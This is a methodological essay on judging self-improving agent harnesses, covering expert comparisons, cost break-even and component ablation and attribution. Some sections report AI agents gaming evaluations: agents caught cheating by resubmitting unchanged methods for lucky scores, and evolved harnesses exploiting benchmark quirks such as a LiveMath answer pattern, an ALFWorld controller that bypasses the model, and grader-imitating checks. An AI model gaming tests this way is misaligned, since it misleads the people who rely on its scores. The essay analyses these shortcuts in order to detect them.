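In the running example, the seed agent fails 120 of 200 tasks. Suppose 60 of those failures come from common omissions, such as commands that never time out or outputs too long for the model to read. Many edits would fix some of them, so even a mediocre improver makes quick progress. An expert's harness would avoid those failures from the start, leaving the same improver only the 60 harder ones. Hu and Tang's prompts followed this pattern, since most rewrites after the first did not improve a one-sentence instruction.

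*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents evolve alongside the agents that grade them. One of its searches began with mini-SWE-agent, a very small coding harness with a single command-line tool. GPT-6 Astra attempted the tasks at its low reasoning setting and wrote the edits to the harness at its high one. The table compares the evolved harness with mini-SWE-agent's official benchmark results, averaged over four attempts per task, on the same 28 held-out software tasks.

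| Reasoning setting | Seed harness | Evolved harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 82.1% | 13.3 |
| Medium | 76.8% | 85.7% | 8.9 |
| High | 83.0% | 85.7% | 2.7 |

An engineer who switched the seed harness to the high reasoning setting would have matched the evolved harness at the low one. Extra reasoning uses more compute on every task, so the evolved harness may still be the better choice. But at the high setting, it leads the seed harness by less than one task out of 28, and a paper that reported only the low setting would have given a very different impression of its advantage.

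A team can test for a weak seed by starting the same loop from the expert's harness. If the gain disappears, the loop had mostly been catching up with standard practice.

### What counts as the same effort

An expert comparison is at matched effort when both sides get the same allowance of each item in this table.

| Item | What to match | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Working time or cost | Total spending on salaries, model calls and computing | The human design took months that nobody counted |
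| Evaluation runs | The number of scored attempts and the detail in the results | The loop scores 99 versions and the expert scores one |
| Development tasks and traces | Access to the same tasks and logs, with no access to held-out tasks | The expert works from a written description of the benchmark |
| Permitted components | Tools, editable files, AI assistance and running cost per task | The loop may add web search and the expert may not |
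| Model | The same model and reasoning setting inside both harnesses | The expert's harness runs on an older model |
| Tuning for that model | Time for both sides to adjust prompts and settings to it | The expert's prompt corrects errors that only an earlier model made |

Experts also differ in skill, so one expert's harness is as weak a basis for a conclusion as a single run of the loop. A careful study would commission harnesses from several experts and report the average score as well as the best.

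Matching the two budgets item by item is hard because an expert and a loop have different expenses. In the earlier cost example, a loop that read traces cost $1,980 for 99 edits, including $10 to score each one. The same money can buy ten hours of work and 48 evaluations from an expert who charges $150 an hour. If the expert must also run 99 evaluations, only 6.6 hours remain, or four minutes to think about each result. Giving the expert the whole sum and letting them divide it, as the loop's designer did, is fairer.

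Instead of commissioning a new harness, the team could download a published one. Two hours to install it and one evaluation would cost $310. Suppose the held-out scores are 40% for the seed agent, 54% for the evolved agent, 50% for the commissioned harness and 58% for the published one. A team that wants a good agent should skip the loop and install the published harness. A team whose problem has no published harness should prefer the loop to the engineer. The published harness can beat the loop even though the engineer doesn't, because it may contain hundreds of hours of work that somebody else paid for. Comparing the loop with a published harness therefore shows whether to run the loop at all, while comparing it with a commissioned one shows whether the loop makes better use of a given sum than an expert does.

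### When a human design already exists

El and colleagues worked out when an automatically designed agent becomes cheaper to use than an existing human one. Its total cost is a fixed design cost, *C*₀, plus a running cost, *C*ᵢ, for each of *n* questions:

total cost = *C*₀ + *n* × *C*ᵢ

They then compared the cost per correct answer with that of the best human-designed agent in their starting library, and counted the library's own design cost as zero. Setting the two costs per correct answer equal gives

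break-even *n* = *C*₀ / (human agent's running cost × accuracy ratio − new agent's running cost)

where the accuracy ratio is the new agent's accuracy divided by the human agent's. For example, suppose the human agent answers 60% of questions correctly at 1 cent each, and the new one answers 66% correctly at 1.05 cents. If the design cost $10, the new agent breaks even after 20,000 questions. If it costs 1.1 cents or more to run, it never does, however many questions it answers.

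In their experiments, automated design paid off on only two of four datasets, the reading-comprehension test DROP and the general-knowledge test MMLU. It did so only after about 15,000 questions, and only when the search did not use its own earlier designs. Accuracy rose most in multilingual mathematics, from 38.4% to 53.5%, when the search built on its best designs so far, but no version of the search broke even there. By the formula, the agent with the 53.5% score must have cost at least a third more per question to run.

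The calculation includes only the computing cost of a wrong answer, so it suits tasks where someone can check answers cheaply. If errors are expensive, a more accurate agent may be worth using even at a higher cost per correct answer.

Counting human design as free is right for a buyer who can download the library. Including its cost would not have made the search compare any better, because the search used the same library designs as examples, and a team that had to pay for them would have paid in both cases. El and colleagues measured the value that the search added to existing human designs.

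Iacob and colleagues also used a published human design for writing proofs of Olympiad mathematics problems. IMO25, a pipeline by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, drafts, checks and revises proofs. It performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The evolved prover started from a single model call with no Olympiad-specific code. Each prover attempted 20 problems, and three automatic graders marked each solution out of 7. One of the graders had evolved alongside the evolved prover.

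| Prover | Mean mark, all three graders | Mean mark without the co-evolved grader | Full marks, all three graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO25, human-designed | 4.07 | 4.08 | 55.0% |
| Evolved with an evolving grader | 4.33 | 4.03 | 48.3% |
| Evolved with a fixed grader | 3.73 | 3.60 | 45.0% |

The evolved prover led on mean mark only when the panel included its co-evolved grader. That grader gave it full marks on 60% of problems, compared with 40% and 45% from the other two. All three graders gave the IMO25 prover full marks on 55%. The co-evolved grader may still have been right, because it agreed more closely with human marks than the others did on a separate set of proofs. Having people mark the 40 proofs from these two provers would take little work and would settle the question.

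Even without that grader, an evolved agent that matches an expert pipeline from such a modest start is a notable result. Iacob and colleagues' search had used about 88 million tokens when it found this prover. Those tokens would cost about $440 at the price they quote, which would pay for about three hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour. The search also relied on proofs marked by people to select the grader.

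The result doesn't show that the two provers are equally good, though. The reported standard error is about 0.4 marks, but it treats three marks on the same proof as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Huang and Yang had also reported their IMO25 results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the new comparison used GPT-5.5 at its low setting. An expert with a few hours to adapt the pipeline might have improved it.

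Another agent in the same study predicts whether a conference accepted a paper, and its published results show what such an adjustment might be. An existing human-written reviewing prompt scored 63% on 100 held-out papers, compared with 84% for an evolved reviewer. Half of the papers had been accepted, but the human-written prompt accepted only 13. At 63% accuracy, all 13 must have been correct, so its 37 errors were all rejections of accepted papers. Anyone who saw results like these on the development papers would have told the model to be less strict. The evolved reviewer got that feedback, while the people who wrote the prompt had no chance to adapt it to this dataset.

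### When only one side can learn from its mistakes

Of two larger comparisons, one gave people more feedback and the other gave agents more. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared skills written by people with skills agents wrote for themselves, on 87 tasks from eight fields. For the self-written skills, each task took two sessions. In the creator session, an agent read the task, explored its environment, and wrote skills using Anthropic's official skill-writing guide, under instructions not to solve the task. In the solver session, a fresh agent attempted the task with those skills but without the creator's reasoning.

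| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated human skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% (−8.1) | 61.2% (+18.2) |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% (−11.3) | 66.5% (+19.7) |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% (−11.5) | 60.8% (+24.8) |

The human skills did far better in these figures, but the efforts behind the two sets of skills were far from equal. The creator wrote its skills in one pass and never saw a solver use them. The human skills were finished work from the top quarter of public skills by quality, with an average rating of 10.1 out of 12, against 6.2 for public skills in general. Reviewers also tried each proposed task with and without its skills and rejected tasks where the skills made no measurable difference, so the benchmark's design favours its human skills. Some of the most successful human skills also specified a file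 format or a property that the task's test checks.

The agents did worse with their own skills than with none, which is harder to explain. Li and colleagues audited 12 solver runs, picked mostly for extreme results, and found that in ten of them the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. But an unread skill can't lower a score by itself. In the Claude Code runs, the creator and solver sessions shared one working environment, and writing skills sometimes used up the run before the solver had produced anything. On one task, the creator made a correct file but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task, and the run then failed.

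Some skills were also wrong. One gave millimetres as the definite unit of a 3D scan, and the solver reported a mass off by a factor of a thousand. Li and colleagues later changed that test to accept the millimetre reading, so a few of the failures may be due to the tests rather than the skills. The clearest success for a self-written skill was no better as evidence, because the creator had listed the exact page elements that the test would check.

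Skills seem to do better when models revise them in a loop. When Lin and colleagues let three models revise their own skills on nearly the same set of tasks, scores rose by 1.1 to 4.6 points. Human-written skills still did much better, but the models and harnesses differed, and the revised skills had to help with later tasks that the improver had not yet seen. A matched experiment would let the skill-writing model see several solver runs and revise its skills, and would give a human author the same runs and a fixed number of hours.

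In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), the agents got feedback that the people they were compared with did not. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and invented training methods to reduce ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy, in small language models. They were improving other models, not themselves, but a comparison with human experts works the same way. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, shared their results, and proposed between 44 and 221 methods per fault. Each method got about half an hour of training on one GPU and a score on three to five benchmarks.

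For the human comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. The study's team implemented these ideas and ran the training three times for each. On average, the agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours. For deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the researchers. The paper's chart shows 82% for the agents.

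Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. They treat it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search through many methods, and people refine the promising ones.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model calls, so five agents running for 48 hours cost at most $960. A researcher cost $150 an hour, or $1,200 for a full eight hours. Excluding GPUs, one human idea therefore cost about as much as a whole agent run. But the effort was still unequal, because the agents could learn from dozens or hundreds of scored attempts, while a researcher had none. One chart also compares the average of the agents' best methods with the average human idea, on the benchmarks whose scores the agents were trying to raise, so luck and overfitting could have inflated the agents'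 results. They cannot account for all of the agents' success, though, because the agents' leading methods also beat the untrained models on a separate held-out benchmark for all ten faults.

The study's records would allow a closer comparison of the researchers' ideas with each agent's first proposal, which the agent also made before it had any scores of its own. If the first proposals did about as well as the human ideas, feedback and repeated attempts produced most of the agents' lead. If they did much better, the agents were also better at inventing methods.

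Repeated attempts also give an agent more ways to cheat. The monitors found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs, and the team excluded those runs. In some, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, which amounts to deliberately running a no-op loop.

In another experiment, new agent runs that each started from one of the human ideas did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction. All of the agents had begun by reading the same human research papers, so this result doesn't mean that human ideas were worthless.

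### When the loop starts from the expert's design

A loop can come close to an expert's result because the expert's design was in it from the start. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) builds on SEAL, a method in which a model reads a passage, writes training text about it, trains on that text, and then answers questions without seeing the passage again. In SEAL, a human-written template specifies what kind of text the model should write. Cheong and colleagues had the model, Qwen3-8B, write the templates and choose the training settings itself.

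In one version, the model also saw an archive of the two best and two worst templates so far. Every version tried 750 sets of training text per round, so the search budgets matched. The table shows accuracy on questions about 200 validation passages, and most entries have a margin of error of about 3 points.

| Template | At the start | Best round | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: rewrite the passage in several ways | 50.3% | 50.3% | 40.7% |
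| Human: list the passage's implications | 20.3% | 27.9% | 27.4% |
| Model-written, no archive | 26.3% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Model-written, with archive | 4.4% | 45.1% | 36.5% |

At its peak, the model with the archive was 5 points behind the best human template. By that round, repeated training had lowered the human template's accuracy to 45.6%, so the two were nearly equal. The very low starting accuracy came from a training setting so aggressive that it damaged the model.

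However, Cheong and colleagues started the archive with human templates from SEAL, including the "rewrite" template itself and a longer version of the "implications" one. The model's best template combined these two, asking for rewrites of the passage in several formats and then a list of implications. None of the model's own templates ever displaced those two from the top of the archive, so the only successful examples it could learn from were human ones. Without the archive, it did no better than the weaker human template. Starting with an empty archive would show how much the memory itself contributed.

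Some mismatches favoured the model. It could adjust its training settings, while the human templates used SEAL's settings for an older model, Qwen2.5-7B. Even so, the "rewrite" template stayed ahead of the model in every round.

### What a win or a loss says about the source of a gain

The formula for the self-generated gain *G* does not include an expert's score. Suppose the comparator without the loop scores 42% on held-out tasks, the evolved agent 54% and an expert's harness 60%. The evolved agent scores 6 points below the expert's harness, but *G* is still 54 − 42 = 12 points. Scoring below an expert therefore doesn't show that the gain came from outside the loop.

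Beating an expert also doesn't show that the gain was self-generated. Suppose the evolved agent scores 54% and the expert's harness scores 50%. If the same model could have reached 55% by writing independent harnesses at the same total cost, *G* is −1, and the loop did slightly worse than no loop. The evolved agent could also have won because a stronger model wrote the edits, or because the loop included an expert design from the start.

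A comparison with an expert is still the best way to judge what a gain is worth. A twelve-point gain over a seed agent that no engineer would have deployed may have little practical value, while even a three-point gain over a well-tuned expert harness could matter to everyone who uses it. If the loop beats an expert who put in the same effort, that also supports the claim that it can replace some engineering work on the agent, but it doesn't show whether the loop can replace the engineers who built the improver. In AIDE², for example, a human-engineered agent served as an improver, and testing whether an evolved improver is better requires having both improve the same agent.

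## Which parts of the evolved agent produce the gain?

An evolved harness can contain dozens of changes, and usually only some of them help. If the invented team's agent gained 15 points, a new tool for running tests might account for most of the rise, while a memory file did nothing and a rule in the prompt exploited a quirk of the benchmark. To find out which changes helped, the team has to alter one part of the agent at a time and measure its score again after each change.

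### Four component experiments

Researchers can test a component in four ways, and each answers a different question.

| Procedure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Knockout: remove the component from the evolved agent | Does the finished agent need it, given everything else it contains? |
| Addition: put the component into the seed agent | Does it help on its own? |
| Removal with a rerun: forbid the component and run the whole loop again | Can the loop reach the same score another way? |
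| Neutralization: disable a suspected shortcut and leave the rest alone | How much of the score depends on the shortcut? |

The same component can look important in one experiment and minor in another. Suppose that removing the test-running tool from the evolved agent lowers its score by 6 points. Adding the tool to the seed agent raises the score by only 2 points, because the seed can't handle long test output. When the team forbids the tool and reruns the loop, the new evolved agent scores only 1 point lower than the original evolved agent, because the improver has added an instruction to run the tests from the command line. The finished agent relies heavily on the tool, but the loop could have done almost as well without it.

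At SICA's price, rerunning the loop once for each of ten components would cost about $70,000, and one rerun each wouldn't be enough if the loop's results vary. Knockouts and additions only require new evaluations of harnesses the team already has.

In a knockout test, the team should score the complete evolved agent again alongside the reduced versions. Otherwise, if its original score was lucky, every removal would appear to do harm. If the removed component is a long piece of text, replacing it with a placebo of the same length separates the effect of losing its content from the effect of shortening the prompt.

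### Why single removals mislead

Suppose an agent has a log for recording facts and an instruction to check the log before answering. Together they add 8 points, but neither helps alone. Another agent has two components that each make it run the tests before submitting, so either one alone adds 8 points and including both adds no more.

| Components present | Score if the two need each other | Score if the two are redundant |
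|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 40 |
| A only | 40 | 48 |
| B only | 40 | 48 |
| Both | 48 | 48 |

When the components need each other, removing either one lowers the score by 8 points. The two removal effects therefore sum to 16 points, twice the actual gain, while adding either component alone yields no gain. When the components are redundant, removing either one changes nothing, while adding either one alone raises the score by 8 points, so the two addition effects sum to 16. A team that relied on removals might delete both redundant components as useless and lose all 8 points.

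The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids counting the gain twice. It averages a component's contribution over all the orders in which someone could add the components. If the log comes first, it adds 0 and the instruction then adds 8. If the instruction comes first, it adds 0 and the log adds 8. Each therefore gets

(0 + 8) / 2 = 4 points

and the shares add up to the actual gain. The redundant components also get 4 points each, so the Shapley value can't distinguish the two situations. The interaction can:

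interaction = score with both − score with A − score with B + score with neither

The interaction is +8 for the components that need each other and −8 for the redundant ones. The team should keep both components if the interaction is positive, and can probably drop either one if it is negative.

Shapley values also depend on how the team divides up the harness. If the team splits the instruction into two files that are both necessary, all three components get 2.7 points each, so the log's share falls from 4 even though the agent hasn't changed. The Shapley value is one convention for sharing credit, and others would give different shares.

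A component's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the components could be added. Calculating it exactly requires a score for every combination of components, or 1,024 scores for ten components. A team can instead estimate it by averaging over a random sample of orders. With ten components, 20 orders require scoring at most 182 different harnesses.

In *DAAF*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this sampling method on an agent that handles customer service for a telephone company. They replaced parts of the agent, such as its support procedure or its policy text, with alternatives fixed in advance. When they made one replacement at a time, 11.36% of the effects differed from zero, compared with 31.02% when they tested replacements in combination with others. Some of the increase may be noise, because each run either passes or fails and an average over several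 combinations has more chances to differ from zero. Still, testing one replacement at a time probably missed many effects.

### A lessons file that needed a ledger

The components of a real harness can depend on each other. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) evolved harnesses for small models on DeepPlanning, a benchmark of multi-day travel plans that a program scores. Another model, Kimi K3, proposed the edits. The seed harness already had several human-written components: a ledger that tracks the task's state, an exit gate that checks the agent's work before submission, a checkpoint partway through, and four hard blocks that stop certain actions.

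For Qwen3.5-9B, the loop accepted only three edits, all to a file of lessons from earlier runs, so the final harness was the seed harness plus that file. The table gives scores out of 100 on 72 held-out tasks. Differences below 3.5 points are within the noise.

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| No harness components | 34.6 |
| Ledger and other seed components, no lessons | 36.2 |
| Lessons, no ledger | 29.2 |
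| Complete harness | 43.8 |

The complete harness scored 9.2 points above the bare model. The ledger alone made no measurable difference, and the lessons alone lowered the score. Removing the ledger from the complete harness lowered the score by 14.6 points, and removing the lessons lowered it by 7.6. These drops add up to 22.2 points, more than the harness's total gain.

The lessons did harm partly because they referred to the ledger, which had been removed. In the runs without it, 61 of 95 final plans cited ledger entries that didn't exist. Removing the ledger disabled the exit gate and checkpoint too, because they depend on it. A cleaner knockout would also have deleted the lines about the ledger from the lessons file.

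Several other components made no measurable difference. Removing the checkpoint, the exit gate or the hard blocks, all written by people, changed the 9B harness's held-out score by less than 3 points. For the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, the loop had added middleware, which is code that runs between the model and its tools, and rewritten several prompts and policies. Removing the middleware lowered the score by 0.1 points and undoing the rewrites lowered it by 2.7, both within the 5-point noise for that experiment. Removing the tools the loop had invented lowered the score by 9.0 points, and removing its lessons file lowered it by 12.0. Removing everything the loop had added lowered it by only 12.7, so the tools and the lessons also depended on each other.

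A component can matter for one model but not another. Removing the exit gate lowered the 4B model's held-out score by 7.7 points, although the gate was dispensable for the 9B model. Without it, the 4B model produced a usable plan for 73% of held-out tasks, down from 88%.

When a knockout changes nothing, the component may never run, it may run without helping, or another component may do the same job. The 4B loop, for example, accepted an edit that switched on a self-check whose prompt file didn't exist. Tian and colleagues found three more such edits when they ran the loop on web-browsing tasks, and they now require evidence that an edit's code has run at least once before they judge the edit. Logs can identify components that never run, but finding redundant ones requires removing them together.

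### Adding single components to a simple seed

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) added each of four evolved components separately to the seed harness. The seed harness gave a coding agent one tool, for running shell commands. Their loop, AHE, improved the agent over ten rounds on all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.4 ran the agent, analysed its failures and wrote the edits, so the gain didn't depend on a stronger improver.

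| Harness | Score | Change from seed |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 69.7% | |
| Seed + evolved memory | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| Seed + evolved tools | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| Seed + evolved middleware | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| Seed + evolved system prompt | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| Complete evolved harness | 77.0% | +7.3 |

The individual gains from the three components that helped sum to 11.1 points, compared with 7.3 for the complete harness. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. The memory, middleware and prompt all push the agent to verify its work before finishing, so together they use up its turns on repeated checks. On the 30 hardest tasks, the seed with only the memory added scored 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the complete harness.

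Redundancy is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than these sums make it seem. The 11.1-point total leaves out the loss from the prompt change. With it included, the four changes add up to 8.8 points, only 1.5 more than the complete harness gained, and one task is worth 1.1 points. The gap on the hardest tasks amounts to three tasks.

The prompt's result is also hard to interpret because its 79 lines of general working rules depend on the other evolved components. The prompt may hurt performance in the seed harness but help in the complete one, as the lessons file did on DeepPlanning. Removing the prompt from the complete harness would test this.

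All these scores come from the tasks that the loop used for development. On the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the complete evolved harness solved 75.6% and the seed 75.2%, a difference of two tasks, although the evolved harness used 12% fewer tokens. Much of what the components do may therefore be specific to Terminal-Bench. For example, the middleware makes the agent run a final check that imitates that benchmark's grader.

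AHE also made the improver predict which tasks each round's edits would fix and which they might break. About 34% of the predicted fixes came true, compared with 6.5% for random guesses. Only 12% of the predicted failures came true, compared with 5.6% for random guesses. The improver's predictions are somewhat informative, but they can't replace a component test, especially for finding edits that break tasks.

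### Removing components from a finished harness

*Harness²* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites the harness separately for each task by comparing several attempts, without seeing the correct answer. In the knockout experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash did the tasks and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the edits. The average score on WorkBuddy-Bench, which covers programming, web and office work, rose from 72.4 to 80.8.

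| | Code | Web | Office | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain over the original harness | 7.4 | 8.4 | 9.4 | 8.4 |
| Loss without skills | 3.6 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Loss without scripts | 1.5 | 2.3 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Loss without prompt components | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The average losses add up to 10.5 points, more than the 8.4 points the complete system gained. On office tasks, they add up to 13.2 points, compared with a gain of 9.4, so the components there seem to depend on each other. This is probably because skills can call scripts, so deleting the scripts also breaks some skills. On programming tasks, the losses and the gain nearly match. Xu and colleagues warn that their results don't establish additive effects.

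The losses may also be overstated. The score of 80.8 comes from the main experiment, in which a model selected the best of several finished outputs for each task. If the reduced harnesses ran without this selection, they would have scored lower even if the missing component had no effect. Rerunning the complete harness under the same conditions as the reduced ones would settle this. The loss of 1.5 points without the prompt components could also be noise, since the standard deviation between repeated runs was as high as 2.5 points in the main experiments.

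How to interpret the effect of removing a skill depends on what the skill contains. Opus is instructed to write verified facts about the current task into the harness, such as which entries in two files match. Removing a skill can therefore take away the solution to a difficult step instead of a general ability.

These knockouts measure what the components contribute once they are in the harness. Xu and colleagues note that the knockouts don't test whether the system could have compensated if a component had been unavailable from the start. The closest test removed parts of the improver and reran the process on a smaller budget. The complete improver reached 77.5, compared with 74.4 without its library of earlier harnesses and 75.9 without the step that combines edits.

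Average scores can also hide harm to particular tasks. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen evolved agents with their seeds, using eight attempts at each task. Every evolved agent gained some tasks that its seed had never solved and lost others, failing all eight attempts where its seed had succeeded at least once. In one case, the average success rate rose by 5.2 points even though the agent lost ten tasks. A component that gains six tasks and loses five would look almost useless on average, but it might be valuable if the agent used it only on the tasks where it helps.

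### Separating extra compute and shortcuts from the rest

A component can raise the score by making the agent spend more compute on each task, or by exploiting a quirk of the benchmark. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, introduce a method, HDA, that separates both effects from the rest of the gain. It needs scores for four agents on the development tasks: the seed agent, the evolved agent, the seed agent with as much compute per task as the evolved agent uses, and the evolved agent with its detected shortcuts disabled. If *S* is an agent's score, then

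extra compute: *T* = *S*(seed with matched compute) − *S*(seed)

overfitting: *O* = *S*(evolved) − *S*(evolved without shortcuts)

remainder: *R* = *S*(evolved without shortcuts) − *S*(seed with matched compute)

The three parts add up to the difference between the evolved agent and the seed. Ding and colleagues write the remainder as G, but it differs from the self-generated gain *G*, which compares agents on held-out tasks and also subtracts the gain that could have been achieved with the same search budget without the loop.

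Suppose the invented team's evolved agent scores 55% and its seed scores 40%, but the evolved agent makes three times as many model calls per task. When the seed attempts each task three times and takes the most common answer, its score rises to 46%. Disabling an overfitted shortcut in the evolved agent lowers its score to 52%. Extra compute then accounts for 6 points of the 15-point gain and overfitting for 3, leaving 6 points that neither explains.

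An AI agent compares the two harnesses' model calls or tokens per task and proposes a way to give the seed as much compute as the evolved agent uses. A person then reviews the proposal. The seed might answer several times and take a majority vote, or it might get credit for a task if any of its attempts passes. The second option requires a grader, which a deployed agent often lacks. If the evolved agent uses no more compute than the seed, *T* is zero.

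The AI agent reads the evolved harness and the available traces to find shortcuts: fixed answers, lookup tables, code that bypasses the model, and rules that fit the way the benchmark's authors built the tasks. It makes the smallest change that disables each one, and a person reviews that decision too.

Ding and colleagues applied HDA to 25 settings, each a combination of a benchmark, a solver model and one of three evolution methods. Meta-Harness rewrites the harness code, SkillOpt edits only a skill file, and AHE can edit several kinds of component. The gain was statistically significant in 21 settings. Across those 21, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra compute for 14%. Together they accounted for more than half of the gain in 14 settings.

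The averages differ greatly between benchmarks. The table averages the shares that Ding and colleagues report for each setting.

| Benchmark | Settings | Overfitting | Extra compute | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (producing many varied answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
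| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

ALFWorld and LiveMath supply 13 of the 21 settings, which raises the overall figure for overfitting. If each benchmark counted equally, overfitting would account for 44% of the gain and extra compute for 22%. The overall averages therefore depend on the mix of benchmarks, and would be quite different with more software tasks.

The most extreme result came from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding a tomato, heating it and putting it on a table. Meta-Harness, with Opus 4.8 as the improver, evolved a harness for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. The harness grew from 66 to 503 lines, and its score on the 50 development games rose from 0 to 100%. But it had become a rule-based controller that never called the model. It contained a table of 47 objects with their likely locations, fixed patterns for reading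 the task, and recipes such as using the fridge to cool things. HDA attributed the whole gain to overfitting.

The controller also solved 93.3% of the held-out games, including some with task types missing from the development set. All the games share the same objects and rules, and Ding and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.8 already knew the benchmark from training. Held-out games therefore couldn't expose the problem. A simpler check would have been to replace the model with one that returns blank text, which would have left the score unchanged.

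The controller's success is not evidence of what the small model can do with a better harness, and a stronger model wrote all of the controller's code. The controller is still worth keeping for someone who only wants to play ALFWorld, since it works and costs almost nothing to run.

The shortcut on LiveMath comes from the wording of the questions. In 21 of the 35 development questions, one option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. This option is the right answer all 21 times, so choosing it whenever it appears earns 60% without any mathematics. All three evolution methods found the shortcut. Meta-Harness wrote code that looks for the phrase, SkillOpt made the option the default choice, and AHE added an instruction to the prompt. The test questions have the same pattern. The 0.8B model, using the harness that Meta-Harness evolved for it, correctly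 answered all 53 test questions containing the option but only 22 of the other 71.

On SWE-bench Verified, most of the gain remained after subtracting what came from a benchmark-specific rule and from extra model calls. The evolved harness for Qwen3-4B solved 13 more of the 48 development tasks than its seed did. Three of the 13 came from a rule that warns the agent when its patch is large, which works because repairs in this benchmark are usually small. Three more disappeared when the seed was given extra attempts to match the evolved agent, which made 1.44 times as many model calls. The other seven came from mechanisms such as a message telling the agent that its last command hadn't changed any file. That message would probably help on other software projects, but the patch-size rule could make the agent abandon a long, correct repair.

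### What the shares leave uncertain

The overfitting share depends on what the reviewer counts as overfitting. Heating food in a microwave, for example, is both common sense and a recipe for ALFWorld. When SkillOpt wrote similar recipes and likely object locations as instructions for Qwen3.5-4B, HDA attributed 44% of the gain to overfitting and left 56% as remainder. Having two people review the same harnesses independently would show how much the shares depend on one person's judgement.

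Compute matching is also approximate. On CREATE, the comparison gave the seed agent three attempts per question, over a fifth more than the 2.46 model calls that the harness evolved by AHE averaged. The 75% attributed to extra compute is therefore probably somewhat high.

HDA also limits overfitting to between 0 and 100% of the gain, limits extra compute to whatever percentage is left, and calls the rest the remainder. If overfitting accounted for 12 of 15 points and extra compute for 6, the true remainder would be −3 points, but the reported shares would be 80%, 20% and 0%. On CREATE, the original harness for Qwen3.6-35B scored higher than the evolved one when given the same compute, but the reported remainder of 0% doesn't show this.

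Like other component tests, HDA has a problem with interactions. It measures the effect of extra compute by adding it to the seed, and the effect of shortcuts by removing them from the evolved agent. If extra attempts and a shortcut solve the same tasks, removing the shortcut may reduce performance only slightly because the extra attempts still solve those tasks. HDA then underestimates what the shortcut could do alone.

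The remainder is only an upper bound on improvement that carries over to other tasks, because it still includes any undetected shortcuts and lucky scores. In two SWE-bench settings, HDA found no shortcuts and no extra compute, so it assigned 100% of the gain to the remainder. Yet both evolved agents did worse than their seeds on held-out tasks. Their development gains were four and six tasks out of 48. The loop had picked each agent for its high score on those same tasks, and the significance test compared it only with the seed, without correcting for the other candidates. Selection could therefore account for much of both gains.

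### From what a component does to who gets the credit

Besides testing what each component does, a team needs to know where it came from, and a minimal seed makes it easier to find out. Lin and colleagues gave AHE's seed only a shell tool because, with a seed already tuned to the benchmark, they couldn't have told whether a gain came from the loop or the seed. Any middleware or stored memory in the final harness must therefore have been added during the run, and the version history shows in which round.

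A component added during the run may still come from outside the agent's own experience. In AHE's first round, a separate agent wrote a few skills after reading the framework's source code and public material about coding agents. The loop could later revise or delete these skills, but they began as outside knowledge. A useful history would therefore record where each component came from as well as when it was added.

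A minimal seed is better for tracing components than for judging the size of the gain, because almost any edit helps a weak agent.

On DeepPlanning, the split of credit between the ledger and the lessons depends on the starting point. Compared with a bare model, the complete harness adds 9.2 points. The Shapley values are 8.1 for the ledger with the components that depend on it and 1.1 for the lessons, so most of the credit goes to the people who wrote the ledger. If the starting point is instead the seed harness, which already had the ledger, the loop's lessons file gets credit for the whole rise of 7.6 points. Both calculations are correct, because the loop did add 7.6 points to what people had built, but its lessons file could not have produced that gain without their ledger.

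Knocking out a component doesn't show whether the improver needed the loop's feedback to find it, even when the component was clearly added during the loop. If removing the test-running tool lowers the score by 9 points, the drop is the same whether the improver invented the tool after studying failed runs, recalled it from training or copied it from a public project. To test whether feedback was needed, the team can count how often such a tool appears in harnesses that the same model writes without traces or with shuffled traces. If it appears in neither set, feedback from the runs probably led to it.

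## Did the improver itself get better?

All the controls so far test the solver. An agent can pass them all even if its improver never gets better, because a fixed improver can keep finding useful edits for many rounds. Papers on recursive self-improvement often claim that the improver got better too, so that the fiftieth version of an agent writes better edits than the first.

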